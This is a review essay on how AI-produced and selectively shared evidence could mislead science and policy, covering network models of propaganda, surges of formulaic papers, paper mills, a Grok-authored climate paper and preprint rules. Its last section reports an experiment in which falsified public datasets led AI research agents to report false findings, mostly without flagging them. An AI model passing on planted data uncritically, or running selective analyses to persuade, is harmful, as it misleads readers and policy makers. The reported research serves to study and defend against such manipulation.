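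The simplest AI recommended the most successful scientist's choices to everyone, which reduced the variety of approaches by 25 percent on average. The AI helped the community when the computational decisions depended little on the other decisions and scientists used it in moderation. Otherwise it did little good, and heavy use did harm. Scientists adopted choices that worked well for someone else but didn't fit the rest of their own approach, and they spent less time exploring.

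Communities with broad expertise lost the most. When each scientist could explore 15 of the 20 decisions alone, the AI helped the community at first but often left it with worse solutions in the end. Picking recommendations at random from the top tenth of scientists helped only when the problem divided neatly into two parts. Telling each scientist which single change would most improve their own approach worked in a much wider range of conditions. Light use of this advice also preserved variety.

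These simulated scientists always know how well their approaches work, so the results show the effects of losing variety, not of misleading evidence. But variety also protected the honest communities in Zollman's models, because someone had to keep testing an option after a run of bad luck. An AI that everyone consults can remove this variety, much as the "Royal Family" did in Bala and Goyal's model. If a few spurious results shape its advice, they affect the whole community at once.

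Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for signs that research topics were narrowing in 41.3 million natural science papers published from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify papers that applied AI methods, about 0.75 percent of the total. They then mapped papers by topic and measured the range that different batches covered. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63 percent smaller range than other papers, and AI use was associated with 22 percent less engagement between scientists. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't.

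Data availability seemed to explain much of the difference, since AI use was concentrated in areas that already had plenty of data. Those are also the areas where a propagandist can most easily order re-analyses. However, most of the AI in this study, which *Nature* accepted for publication, was older machine learning, and scientists who chose to use it may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The study therefore gives only indirect evidence about what coding agents will do.

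AI can also widen research when it supplies data that scientists lacked. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research shifted towards less-studied proteins after AlphaFold's release. Research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They found no similar shift in early drug development so far.

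### What honest scientists gain

If AI makes new studies cheaper for everyone, honest scientists can gain more than the propagandist. In the ten-trial example, an honest study moves readers 0.20 towards the truth, while a propagandist's attempt moves them 0.16 away from it. If both sides run the same number of studies, readers move towards the truth on average.

This advantage depends on the studies being large enough for the effect being studied. The table extends the calculation to harder problems, assuming that both sides run an equal number of studies of the same size and that readers see everything the honest scientists find.

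| Success rate of the better option | Study size above which honest research wins |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 8 trials |
| 51% | About 190 trials |
| 50.1% | About 19,000 trials |

For small effects, honest scientists therefore need AI to make studies larger, not just more numerous. This is possible when the trials take place on a computer or when agents can combine data that many laboratories have already collected. It is harder when each trial needs another patient. Honest scientists may also have less reason to keep running studies, because the tenth replication of a known result does little for a career, while a propagandist benefits from every additional favourable study.

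AI can also help check old studies. In the reproduction tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code got 93 percent of the individual results right and fully reproduced 78 percent of the 54 papers. Codex got 62 percent of the results right and fully reproduced 36 percent of the papers. The researchers chose results that they knew either were reproducible or lacked essential material, so these figures measure the agents' skill rather than the reliability of social science. Earlier AI systems had done much worse on similar tests.

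Agents can also look for mistakes in the papers themselves. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes a test on 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science. With a single request per paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the known errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 for about $0.30 per paper. All the systems together caught 93, and newer models may catch more.

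At these prices, a journal could afford to check every submission and every paper in its archive. But people would still have to judge the output. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were correct.

Checking by AI agents is also better at finding mistakes than at finding selective reporting. An agent that reruns a propagandist's code will get the published result, because the result is real. All seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures. Readers need this information to judge whether a result was one of many attempts. Agents could help by calculating the m-value that Miao and colleagues propose, though this would not reveal unpublished experiments.

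In Kuhle's model, readers begin to check unknown and established authors again if the attention needed to check a paper falls proportionally faster than the effort needed to write one. For example, if the attention needed falls to a quarter each time the writing effort halves, readers eventually check every paper. If checking gets easier more slowly than writing does, the range of authors they check keeps shrinking.

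The models therefore predict that AI will help readers reach the truth when it produces new data in large studies, readers can see all of the results, and checking keeps up with writing. They predict that it will help the propagandist when it mainly produces re-analyses that readers mistake for new evidence, or many small studies of a small effect, and when nobody records the failed attempts.

Machine-checked proofs largely escape the problem. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. Selection doesn't matter either, because a proof that AI agents find after 10,000 failed attempts is as sound as one they find on the first. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) counts formal proofs and executable code among the powerful checks available to mathematicians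 and theoretical physicists. Code gives less protection against a propagandist, because running it confirms what one analysis found but not how many others the propagandist tried. Even with a formal proof, a person has to confirm that the theorem means what the paper claims.

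## How much can these models tell us about real science?

The models of propaganda leave out most of what scientists do. We can test how far to trust them by changing their assumptions and seeing which results stay the same. Researchers have done this repeatedly for one piece of advice, about how closely scientists should be connected.

### Should scientists share more or less?

Zollman's simulations favoured sparse networks, and he expected this to hold however much the two options differed. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by rerunning his model with 4 to 100 scientists, up to several thousand trials per study, and success rates for the better option from 50.1 to 70 percent. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times.

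With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per study, the cycle was less than two percentage points more accurate than the complete network when B succeeded 51 percent of the time. At 52.5 percent, the difference disappeared. The difference grew with smaller studies and shrank with larger communities. In most settings, extra links only helped the community agree sooner. The complete network was never more accurate, so Zollman's ordering may still hold by margins too small to detect.

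The ranking of the networks can reverse if scientists behave differently. Rosenstock and colleagues also reran a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which eight scientists sometimes try the option they think is worse. The cycle performed better when they did this 5 percent of the time, but the complete network performed better when they did it 35 percent of the time. More links also helped the doctors in Holman and Bruner's model, who faced a biased company.

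Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, looked at what is best for the public. They simulated 20 scientists and 20 citizens. The citizens initially favoured A and did no research, but they saw the results of every study, with nobody selecting the evidence. In the main simulations, B succeeded 55 percent of the time, each study had five trials, and random networks linked the scientists.

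When everyone accepted every result, denser networks helped the scientists but harmed the public. An isolated scientist who gets a few bad results stops testing B and never discovers the mistake, so fewer than half of isolated scientists ended up favouring B. But some of the 20 scientists usually kept testing, and the citizens, who saw all their results, came to favour B. In a complete network, a few bad results can lead every scientist to stop testing B, which leaves the citizens with no new evidence.

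The result for scientists seems to contradict Zollman's. This is probably partly because Ferrari and colleagues counted how many individual scientists were right, and very sparse networks can cut some scientists off from the evidence.

The researchers then added affinity bias, a tendency to trust people with similar beliefs. An agent who hears a report gives it a probability of being true equal to

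1 − α × (the gap between the two agents' credences),

or zero if this is negative. The number α sets the strength of the bias. If α is 2, a citizen with a credence of 0.25 completely disbelieves a scientist with a credence of 0.75. Only scientists with credences above 0.5 test B, and every citizen starts below 0.5, so the public tends to distrust the people who produce the evidence.

With this bias, few networks persuaded more than half of the citizens. Moderately connected networks did best, because scientists with few links received too little evidence they would believe, and misleading results spread too quickly in dense networks. When α was 4, even the best networks persuaded only about a quarter of the citizens.

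The formula could have exaggerated the effect because citizens treat reports they disbelieve as false, so a good result for B can slightly lower their credence in B. But the results were almost the same when Ferrari and colleagues used O'Connor and Weatherall's formula, in which agents ignore reports they fully distrust.

| Model | Setting | Most accurate network |
|---|---|---|
| Zollman | Ten scientists, 1,000 trials per study, B succeeds 50.1% of the time | Sparse |
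| Rosenstock and colleagues | The same, but B succeeds 52.5% of the time or more | No difference |
| Kummerfeld and Zollman | Eight scientists who often try the option they think is worse | Dense |
| Holman and Bruner | Six doctors and a biased company | Dense |
| Ferrari and colleagues | 20 scientists and 20 citizens, no affinity bias | Dense for scientists, sparse for citizens |
| Ferrari and colleagues | The same, with affinity bias (α = 2) | Moderately connected for both |

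These results differ because a community needs someone to keep testing the uncertain option and needs the results to reach the people who can use them, and these needs can conflict. Fewer links between scientists help keep the testing going but hinder the spread of results. Scientists who often explore will keep testing anyway, so they lose little by sharing everything. In Holman and Bruner's model, the company never stops producing evidence, so the doctors mainly need to see each other's honest results.

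Scientists can also avoid agreeing too early without sharing less. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared the number of links with other influences, such as community size and the strength of scientists' initial beliefs, and concluded that reducing links is only one of several solutions. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum amount of data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. But Wu and O'Connor (2021) warn that mechanisms that keep scientists working on different theories can also delay agreement on a successful one. The models therefore don't justify telling scientists in general to share less.

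### Is it enough to show that something could happen?

Philosophers disagree about what such simple models establish. A how-possibly explanation shows that something can happen without showing that it ever does. For example, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that words can't get their meanings by convention unless people already share a language in which to agree on the convention. Brian Skyrms answered with models in which conventions arise from simple learning. One working model is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, however unrealistic the model is.

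Rosenstock and colleagues think models like Zollman's have a more ambitious purpose, which they call how-potentially modelling. These models identify something that might happen in real communities and deserves further study. Further study is most justified if the result holds under many different assumptions, or if we have good reason to think real communities meet the model's conditions. The Zollman effect does poorly on both counts, so Rosenstock and colleagues became less confident that it matters in practice.

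The propaganda model has better historical support. Weatherall and colleagues based their propagandist on the tobacco industry's documented methods, so we know that real companies have selected and shared evidence in this way. But the historical record doesn't show whether real policy makers update their beliefs as the simulated ones do. Tobacco is also an unusually clear case, and a modeller who looks for history that fits a model will often find some.

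In *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja argue that using a model to show that something is possible is often of little value. They borrow a parody from the economist Paul Pfleiderer, in which a model of drinking leaves out liver disease, drunk driving and job loss, and so implies that people should drink all day. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but we learn nothing about alcohol from it. They want modellers to vary the numbers in their models, replace unrealistic assumptions and fit the models to real cases.

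They did this for the research on stomach ulcers. Zollman had suggested that this research went wrong because one misleading study reached too many people. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, they had already changed Zollman's 2010 model so that the better theory became more successful as scientists developed it. The cycle lost its advantage if scientists switched theories only after the rival had looked better for ten rounds, or if they treated theories with similar success rates as equally good.

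Frey and Šešelja then looked for simulated runs that resembled the ulcer case, in which both theories had supporters at the start and the mistaken consensus lasted less than a third of the period. About 7 percent of runs on a cycle matched, compared with 0.6 percent on a complete network, where scientists usually agreed for too much of the run. Wide sharing therefore seems unlikely to have caused the mistake. They think a lack of criticism or caution is a more likely cause, but they matched the model to little more than the timeline and call the work a first step.

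Their objection is strongest when someone uses a model to explain a particular event or recommend a policy. It is weaker against the central claim about propaganda, that real results alone can mislead people. A plausible counterexample is enough to answer the view that only fraud or bad research can mislead the public, because that view claims something is impossible. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman similarly argued in 2021 that models built to show a possibility can rely on plausibility and simplified history.

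The two sides are closer than their labels suggest, since Rosenstock and colleagues also want results that hold under different assumptions. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, describes what we learn by testing models under different assumptions. A new model usually shows that one thing can cause another under conditions nobody has yet worked out, and later studies find those conditions. The Zollman effect, for example, occurs only when the question is hard, nothing else keeps scientists on different theories, and work on one theory reveals nothing about its rival.

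### Which simplifications favour the propagandist?

The propaganda models make several assumptions that real science doesn't meet. We can estimate the effect of relaxing them by extending the earlier example, in which B succeeds 55 percent of the time, 20 scientists run ten-trial studies, and a policy maker reads ten of those studies.

Readers in this example consider only two theories, that B's success rate is 55 percent or that it is 45 percent. A real propagandist can introduce other theories, as the tobacco industry did when it supported research on asbestos, which makes the propagandist stronger. Letting readers consider every possible success rate for B wouldn't protect them. In each round, the ten honest studies contain about 55 successes in 100 trials, and the propagandist adds about 18 successes in 52 trials. The combined success rate is about 48 percent, so the policy maker still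 concludes that B is worse than A.

The propagandist depends heavily on readers who take results at face value. Suppose a reader receives five unfavourable studies but knows that the field ran 20. If B were the worse option, about ten of the 20 should have been unfavourable. A reader who considers only the number of unfavourable studies should therefore multiply the odds in favour of B by about 15, even though all five studies reported more failures than successes.

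But distrust can also make a propagandist more influential. In Ferrari and colleagues' model, people distrust those who disagree with them, so honest scientists lose influence over a sceptical public. A propagandist who seemed to share the public's doubts would keep that influence.

The models also treat studies as independent. Real studies can share a flaw, such as a stain that makes bacteria hard to see, and then misleading results tend to occur together. If each study is as likely to mislead as it would be if the studies were independent, the propagandist gets the same number of spurious results on average, but readers can no longer count on good results to outweigh bad ones in every large batch. The propagandist gains more when readers mistake re-analyses of one dataset for separate studies.

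Peer review would weaken biased production if reviewers rejected very small studies, which are the propagandist's most efficient tool. It would do little against selective sharing, because the propagandist can choose from honest studies that have already passed review. Reviewers' approval might even make those studies more persuasive. In Frey and Šešelja's simulations, scientists improved their work after criticism from supporters of the rival theory, a process related to peer review. This removed the disadvantage of the complete network only if the scientists were also slow to abandon their theories.

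A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. It could defeat selective sharing if it covered the whole field and counted each study once, because the propagandist would have nothing to add. Biased production would still work if the meta-analysis included only published studies, since the propagandist could run new studies and publish only the unfavourable ones.

### What happens when people take part?

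Laboratory experiments can test whether real people behave like simulated ones. In one common design, each person privately draws a few marbles from a bag, hears the earlier guesses, and guesses whether the bag contains more red or more blue. After several people have said red, even someone who drew mostly blue has reason to say red, so later guesses add almost no information about the bag. Zollman reports that real groups mostly lose information this way, as the theory predicts.

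Individual participants fit the theory less well. Some trusted their own marbles instead of following the group, which gave useful information to the people after them. But participants also did not realise they should ignore the later guesses.

In another experiment, more directly relevant to propaganda, Luca Corazzini and colleagues found that people don't discount repeated information enough. This supports Weatherall and colleagues' decision to let policy makers count the same result twice, though the experiment didn't involve scientific studies.

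Experiments on connectivity have produced conflicting results, as the models have. In a 2008 study by Winter Mason and colleagues, less connected groups seemed to do better at harder search problems. Šešelja reports that better-connected groups did better in a 2012 study by Mason and Duncan Watts, and notes that participants could keep searching on their own. Zollman's survey, however, lists the same study among those in which limiting information sometimes helped.

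These experiments tested how people learn from each other, not how they respond to someone who selects the evidence. Researchers can rearrange the links among five or ten people in a laboratory, but they can hardly do so among thousands. Zollman notes that many of the models' large-scale predictions remain untested.

### Do scientists need to consider rival theories?

Hallgren and colleagues asked whether these models need "pluralist" agents, who keep several theories in mind and track how strongly the evidence supports each. "Monist" agents have a single set of estimates, which they adjust as new evidence arrives.

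In one simulation, 16 pluralist agents first saw evidence that burning makes solids lighter, which favoured the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. After 80 rounds, the evidence changed to show that burning makes solids heavier. After a period of uncertainty, the agents switched to the theory that burning takes up oxygen. Monist agents can change their predictions about weight but can't switch theories.

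In another simulation, four agents saw the new evidence clearly and 20 saw only weak signs of it. The 20 came to favour the oxygen theory when agents shared how strongly they supported each theory. When agents shared only what each theory predicted, the 20 moved towards the oxygen theory even more slowly than when nobody communicated.

Hallgren and colleagues conclude that the models need pluralist agents. This conclusion follows partly from how they built the monist agents, which can't represent support for a theory. They also say their results don't establish that pluralism improves scientific discovery, because their agents can't invent theories, choose experiments or report selectively.

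The result doesn't undermine the propaganda models, whose agents already weigh two theories, though very simple ones. But it does point to a gap in them, because their scientists and policy makers share only data. If they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, a well-informed minority could correct the others, but a misled group might spread its false confidence in the same way.

### Which results hold up?

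Rosenstock and colleagues found that two conclusions held in all the models they examined. Communities do better if their members don't all settle on one theory too soon, and the shape of the network matters mainly when the question is hard. Advice about the best network is less reliable, because which network is best depends on how scientists explore, whom they trust and whether anyone is biased.

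Real but selected results can mislead people in quite different kinds of models, both those where agents count successes in trials and those where they exchange arguments, such as Schöppl's. This finding depends on readers not correcting for the selection. The models differ more in how long the damage lasts and in whether a larger scientific community helps the propagandist.

For AI-generated evidence, this means we can be more confident about the direction of some effects than about their size. Hiding unfavourable attempts and splitting data into many small studies should help a propagandist under a wide range of assumptions. The number of studies needed to reverse a reader's opinion, and therefore the cost, depends on the size of the effect being studied, how readers treat related studies and how suspicious they already are.

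## How much AI-generated evidence has entered the scientific record?

Nobody knows how many published studies AI produced, because authors often don't disclose it and a finished paper may show no sign of it. Researchers have instead counted likely signs of AI use, such as a sudden rise in papers from one dataset or chatbot phrases left in the text. These signs don't establish that a paper is false or was written to persuade. AI can help write a good paper, a poor paper can reach a true conclusion, and a false paper may come from someone who only wanted a publication. Most of the available evidence is about AI use and low quality, while the models of propaganda are about people who want to persuade.

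### Papers from open health datasets

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) made the broadest count in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for papers that named any of 36 large health datasets in the title or abstract. They fitted a forecasting model to the paper counts from 2014 to 2022, before chatbots came into wide use, and compared its predictions with the counts from 2023 to 2025. Five datasets had too few papers or too short a history to test. Of the other 31, nine had 2025 counts above the forecast's 95 percent range.

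Researchers published 23,005 papers from those nine datasets in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. The forecast already allowed for growth of about 50 percent since 2022. For comparison, Spick and colleagues also counted papers that mentioned genomics, and found that their number grew by 40 percent over the same period. If the forecast had used that growth rate for the nine datasets, the excess would be about 12,300.

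The titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US government database of health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. In genomics, no word's share of titles changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. The number of papers using each dataset rose sharply in different years, and papers using some others, such as the Cancer Genome Atlas, became less common. This looks more like people reusing a template on one dataset after another than a general rise in productivity.

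However, Spick and colleagues did not review the papers individually or test them for AI text. They could not distinguish paper mills, which mass-produce manuscripts for sale, from individuals using a chatbot. Some of the growth may have legitimate causes, such as new data released by UK Biobank. Authors may also now name their dataset in the abstract more often, which would raise the count without any new research. So 11,577 is an estimate of unexpected papers, and we don't know how many of them an AI wrote or how many are wrong.

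An earlier study from the University of Surrey looked more closely at one of the nine datasets, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). This US survey interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition. An average of four such papers a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

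Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. Each reported a statistically significant link between depression and another factor, and these factors were as varied as vitamin C, cadmium, pesticides and an overactive bladder. Suchak and colleagues applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when researchers test many hypotheses, and only 13 of the 28 links remained significant. The original p-values are also suspicious, because 13 lay between 0.02 and 0.05. When there is no real link, 60 percent of significant results fall in that range.

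The correction may have been too lenient, because it covered only the 28 hypotheses that reached publication. The latest NHANES survey has more than 700 variables. Someone who tested each against depression would find about 35 significant links even if none were real, and could write a paper on every one.

Suchak and colleagues also found signs that researchers had chosen which years of data to use. Fourteen papers studied the same marker of inflammation, but only four used all the years available. Two of the fourteen linked the marker to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. An analyst could pick any of 55 unbroken periods from the ten survey rounds between 1999 and 2018 alone. The papers rarely explained the choice, so readers can't tell whether the researchers had a good reason to restrict the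 data or tried several periods and reported the most favorable result.

*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and the same outcome in the same population as another paper. The number of such papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. If a meta-analysis treated six analyses of the same people as independent studies, the result would look about 2.4 times as precise as it was.

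To test whether AI could produce such copies, the researchers had language models rewrite three published papers, changing the numbers to suit a slightly different group of participants. Each rewrite took about two hours. A leading plagiarism checker found no match with any single source above 5 percent, the level at which editors usually start to worry. The test shows that AI can produce redundant papers that escape the usual checks, but it doesn't show that AI produced the 411 papers.

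These three studies are not independent, because Spick worked on all of them and they all include NHANES. They also rely on timing to connect the growth to AI, although researchers could have written many of the papers using ordinary software that downloads and analyses the survey automatically.

Nothing in these studies suggests that their authors wanted readers to believe a particular conclusion, but a propagandist could still share the studies selectively. A company that wanted to draw attention away from its own product could search the 28 depression papers for another factor to blame, much as Coca-Cola promoted research on exercise.

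### Chatbot text and invented references

Some papers contain direct evidence of AI use. Haider and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, searched for two phrases that ChatGPT often produced at the time, including "as of my last knowledge update". They found 227 papers and judged that a chatbot had been used in 139 of them without disclosure or in a way that seemed deceptive. Only 19 of these were in journals listed by the main citation databases. Most of the rest were in other journals, and some were student or working papers.

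The researchers classed 57 percent of the 139 papers as relevant to policy, including those on computing, which were the largest group. Health and the environment together made up 34 percent. Many of the papers had copies on several websites, so a retraction by the journal would not have removed them from search results.

Haider and colleagues warned that such papers could make "evidence hacking" easier, which they defined as the "strategic and coordinated malicious manipulation of society's evidence base". They showed that material for such manipulation was available, but they did not look for anyone coordinating it. Their sample is also a poor guide to how common AI text was, because it includes only papers whose authors failed to remove one of the two phrases.

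Invented references are a more recent sign. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* describes a study by Zhenyue Zhao, the physicist Paul Ginsparg and others that found nearly 150,000 of them in papers posted in 2025 on four preprint servers, websites where scientists post papers before peer review. Citing a paper that doesn't exist shows that the authors did not check their sources, but their results could still be genuine.

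### Organised fraud

Paper mills were selling fabricated research long before chatbots existed. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,786 papers that experts or screening software had linked to paper mills. The number of suspected papers doubled every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature as a whole doubles every 15 years.

The researchers also found signs that some editors cooperate with the fraud. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, 45 editors had unusual records, such as accepting far more later-retracted papers than chance would explain. These editors, 0.25 percent of the total, handled 1.3 percent of the journal's papers but 30 percent of its retracted ones. An outside business that guarantees publication listed 14 journals on its website in 2018 and 86 in 2024. When a citation database dropped some of the listed journals,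 the business replaced them with others.

Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent growth may have come from people looking harder for fraud. Their data end in early 2024, so we can learn little from them about current AI systems. The data do show that a paper mill industry ready to use cheaper methods already existed. Its customers mostly want publications for their careers, so a paper mill has no reason to favour one side of a debate.

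| Study | AI use | Low quality | False conclusions | Intent to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spick and colleagues | Suggested by timing | Suggested by similar titles | Not tested | Not tested |
| Suchak and colleagues | Suggested by timing | Shown for many papers | Likely for some | Not tested |
| Maupin and colleagues | Shown to be possible | Shown, as repetition | Likely in one case | Not tested |
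| Haider and colleagues | Shown | Suggested by unedited text | Not tested | Not tested |
| Richardson and colleagues | Not measured | Strongly suggested | Likely for many papers | Not tested |

### The climate paper by Grok 3

*A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest documented case of AI-written research in a policy debate. It names Grok 3, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as its lead author. The paper argues that natural causes, not human emissions, dominate changes in the climate, which contradicts decades of evidence. The journal *Science of Climate Change* accepted it 12 days after submission.

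Supporters presented Grok as a neutral judge. AFP reported that a blog post by the Covid-19 contrarian Robert Malone promoting the paper drew more than a million views, and that social media users called the paper the first peer-reviewed climate research led by an AI. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, replied that no credible journal would accept an AI as an author, since a language model can't take responsibility for its work.

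The paper's statement of contributions undermines the claim of neutrality. Grok wrote the text, but its human co-authors told it that it had overlooked papers by sceptics, including co-author Willie Soon, and it revised its assessment after seeing this evidence. The co-authors also had to correct many of its references. In effect, they shared evidence selectively with Grok and then presented its conclusion as independent. Fact-checkers at Black Dot Research noted that Grok 3 disavowed the paper when asked. Both answers are weak evidence about the climate, but together they show how much a chatbot's position can depend on what a user shows it.

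The paper reached lawmakers within a week of its acceptance. On 25 March 2025, a committee of the Alaska Senate discussed a bill to create a commission on the climate emergency. FastDemocracy's *An Act establishing the Alaska Climate Change Emergency Response Commission* (2025) lists the paper among that meeting's documents opposing the bill, but doesn't name who submitted it. The committee still sent the bill forward in April and recommended replacing the original text with a revised version, according to the Alaska Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025).

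The bill then went to the finance committee, and FastDemocracy lists no action after 18 April 2025. We can't attribute the apparent lack of action to the paper, because opponents had sent several other letters, the bill would have cost money, and three of the five senators who signed the committee's report made no recommendation.

This case differs from what the models predict, because the AI reviewed existing literature instead of producing new studies with little effort, and its main appeal was its supposed neutrality. Someone who used AI to run many analyses and publish only the favourable ones would leave far fewer traces, so the shortage of known cases doesn't show that this practice is rare.

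### Have these papers changed what specialists believe?

No study has yet measured whether mass-produced or AI-written papers have changed specialists' beliefs. Such a study would need to show, for example, that a guideline panel reached a different conclusion because of these papers, or that the result of a meta-analysis changes when they are left out.

The closest evidence comes from a small comparison of citations by Maupin and colleagues. They found three papers that used the NHANES health survey to link low vitamin D to depression. A more thorough analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after accounting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total, while the more thorough one had two. A reader who went by the number of papers or citations would probably reach the wrong conclusion.

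But citations are a weak measure of belief, because an author may cite a paper to criticise it or mention it only in passing. Maupin and colleagues also did not adjust for how long each paper had been available. They chose the example because it illustrated the problem, so other topics may not show the same pattern.

Paper-mill articles would be more likely to reach specialists through systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. *Beyond genuine collaboration* cites an estimate that about 0.15 percent of the systematic reviews published from 2013 to 2024 directly cited a retracted paper-mill article. However, journals had retracted only 29 percent of the suspected papers that Richardson and colleagues could trace. If reviews cited the unretracted papers just as often, the share citing any suspected paper would be about 0.5 percent. Counting undetected paper-mill articles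 would raise it further. Most of that period also came before the surge in papers from open datasets.

The GRADE Working Group develops methods that guideline panels use to rate evidence. In August 2026, its paper *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* warned reviewers that searches will now return many formulaic papers alongside sound ones. It advised them to look for implausibly large effects and for analyses not registered in advance. It gave no example of a review or guideline whose conclusion such papers had changed.

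Specialists may be harder to mislead than the readers in the models. They often know which datasets are overused, and can ignore a paper that links depression to another blood marker. The effects may also not have had time to appear, since new research can take years to reach guidelines. There isn't enough evidence yet to distinguish between these explanations.

### What journals and preprint servers have done

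The largest preprint server, arXiv, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions grew by about 10 percent a year over the first eight years and by about 40 percent a year over the next two. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools, which arXiv allows authors to use.

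CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension from arXiv. Before suspending anyone, the server requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or instructions that a chatbot left in the text. On 1 October arXiv also limited how much each person can submit. Avasthi (2026) gives the limit as two submissions a month, including any that arXiv rejects. She objects that it ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have, even when scientists using AI have more genuine results to report. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

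Later in October, openRxiv wrote in *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) that the two main preprint servers for biology and medicine had not yet seen a comparable flood, although AI-assisted submissions were increasing.

Some journals now automatically reject certain kinds of papers based on open datasets, while others ask authors to justify their choice of data and methods. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* points out that AI can write these justifications too.

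These measures mainly address volume and carelessness. A limit on submissions does little to stop someone who publishes under several names, and a search for invented references won't catch a paper with real data, working code and correct citations. None of the measures shows how many analyses the authors tried before choosing one to publish.

Spick and colleagues propose a remedy closer to the one implied by the models. They want the owners of some datasets to approve each use and require researchers to register their analyses in advance. Readers could then compare the published results with the planned analyses, which would make unfavourable results harder to hide. The restrictions would also affect honest researchers, who would lose some of the easy access that lets them check each other's work.

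## Do AI research assistants pass distorted evidence on?

An AI research assistant finds, summarises or analyses evidence for a person. Like the journalist in the propaganda model, it selects which results a reader sees. It can also read far more than a journalist, which could protect readers from selective sharing.

But one assistant can serve many readers, who then all make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 undecided policy makers each read ten ten-trial studies of option B, which succeeds 55 percent of the time. If each picks studies at random from a large field, about 130 of them will see more failures than successes and come to favour option A. If one assistant gives them all the same ten studies, there is a 13 percent chance that all 1,000 will favour A. The average number of mistaken readers is the same, but with a shared assistant no reader has seen the evidence that could correct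 the others. A propagandist also has to mislead only one assistant instead of 1,000 people.

### An experiment with falsified data

In *Distributed Denial of Science* (July 2026), Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether someone could mislead honest scientists through their AI agents without access to the agents. They chose five topics: discrimination in hiring, immigration and birth rates in Europe, the effect of generative AI on people's motivation, race and traffic stops in Philadelphia, and the safety of self-driving cars. For each topic, they made two falsified versions of real public data that pointed in opposite directions. Each version came with documentation that argued for the false conclusion.

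The researchers put one version at a time on an ordinary data-sharing platform, where the agents could find it among genuine datasets. They used private repositories that looked public to the agents, so nobody else would come across the false data.

Each agent received a research request, such as one to study how traffic stop rates in Philadelphia relate to drivers' race. One version of the request was a single neutral sentence, another gave some guidance on methods, and the third asked for a critical analysis. None mentioned a dataset, and the researcher who wrote them worked separately from the one who falsified the data. Three agents, five topics, two false conclusions, three versions of the request and five repetitions made 450 runs.

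The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84 percent of runs. In 49.6 percent, the final report gave false statistics or drew the false conclusion without any caveat, and in another 9.8 percent it did so with some reservation. The two opposite conclusions got into the reports about equally often, so the method seems to work about as well whichever answer the propagandist wants.

The agents flagged a problem with the data in only 27 runs, or 6 percent. They attributed it to a mistake in the methods or reporting in 23 of these runs and clearly identified deliberate manipulation in only four. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the reports, and its labels closely matched those of a researcher who checked 45 of the reports.

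| Agent | Model | False findings without a caveat | Problem flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% of runs | 2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 31% | 11% |

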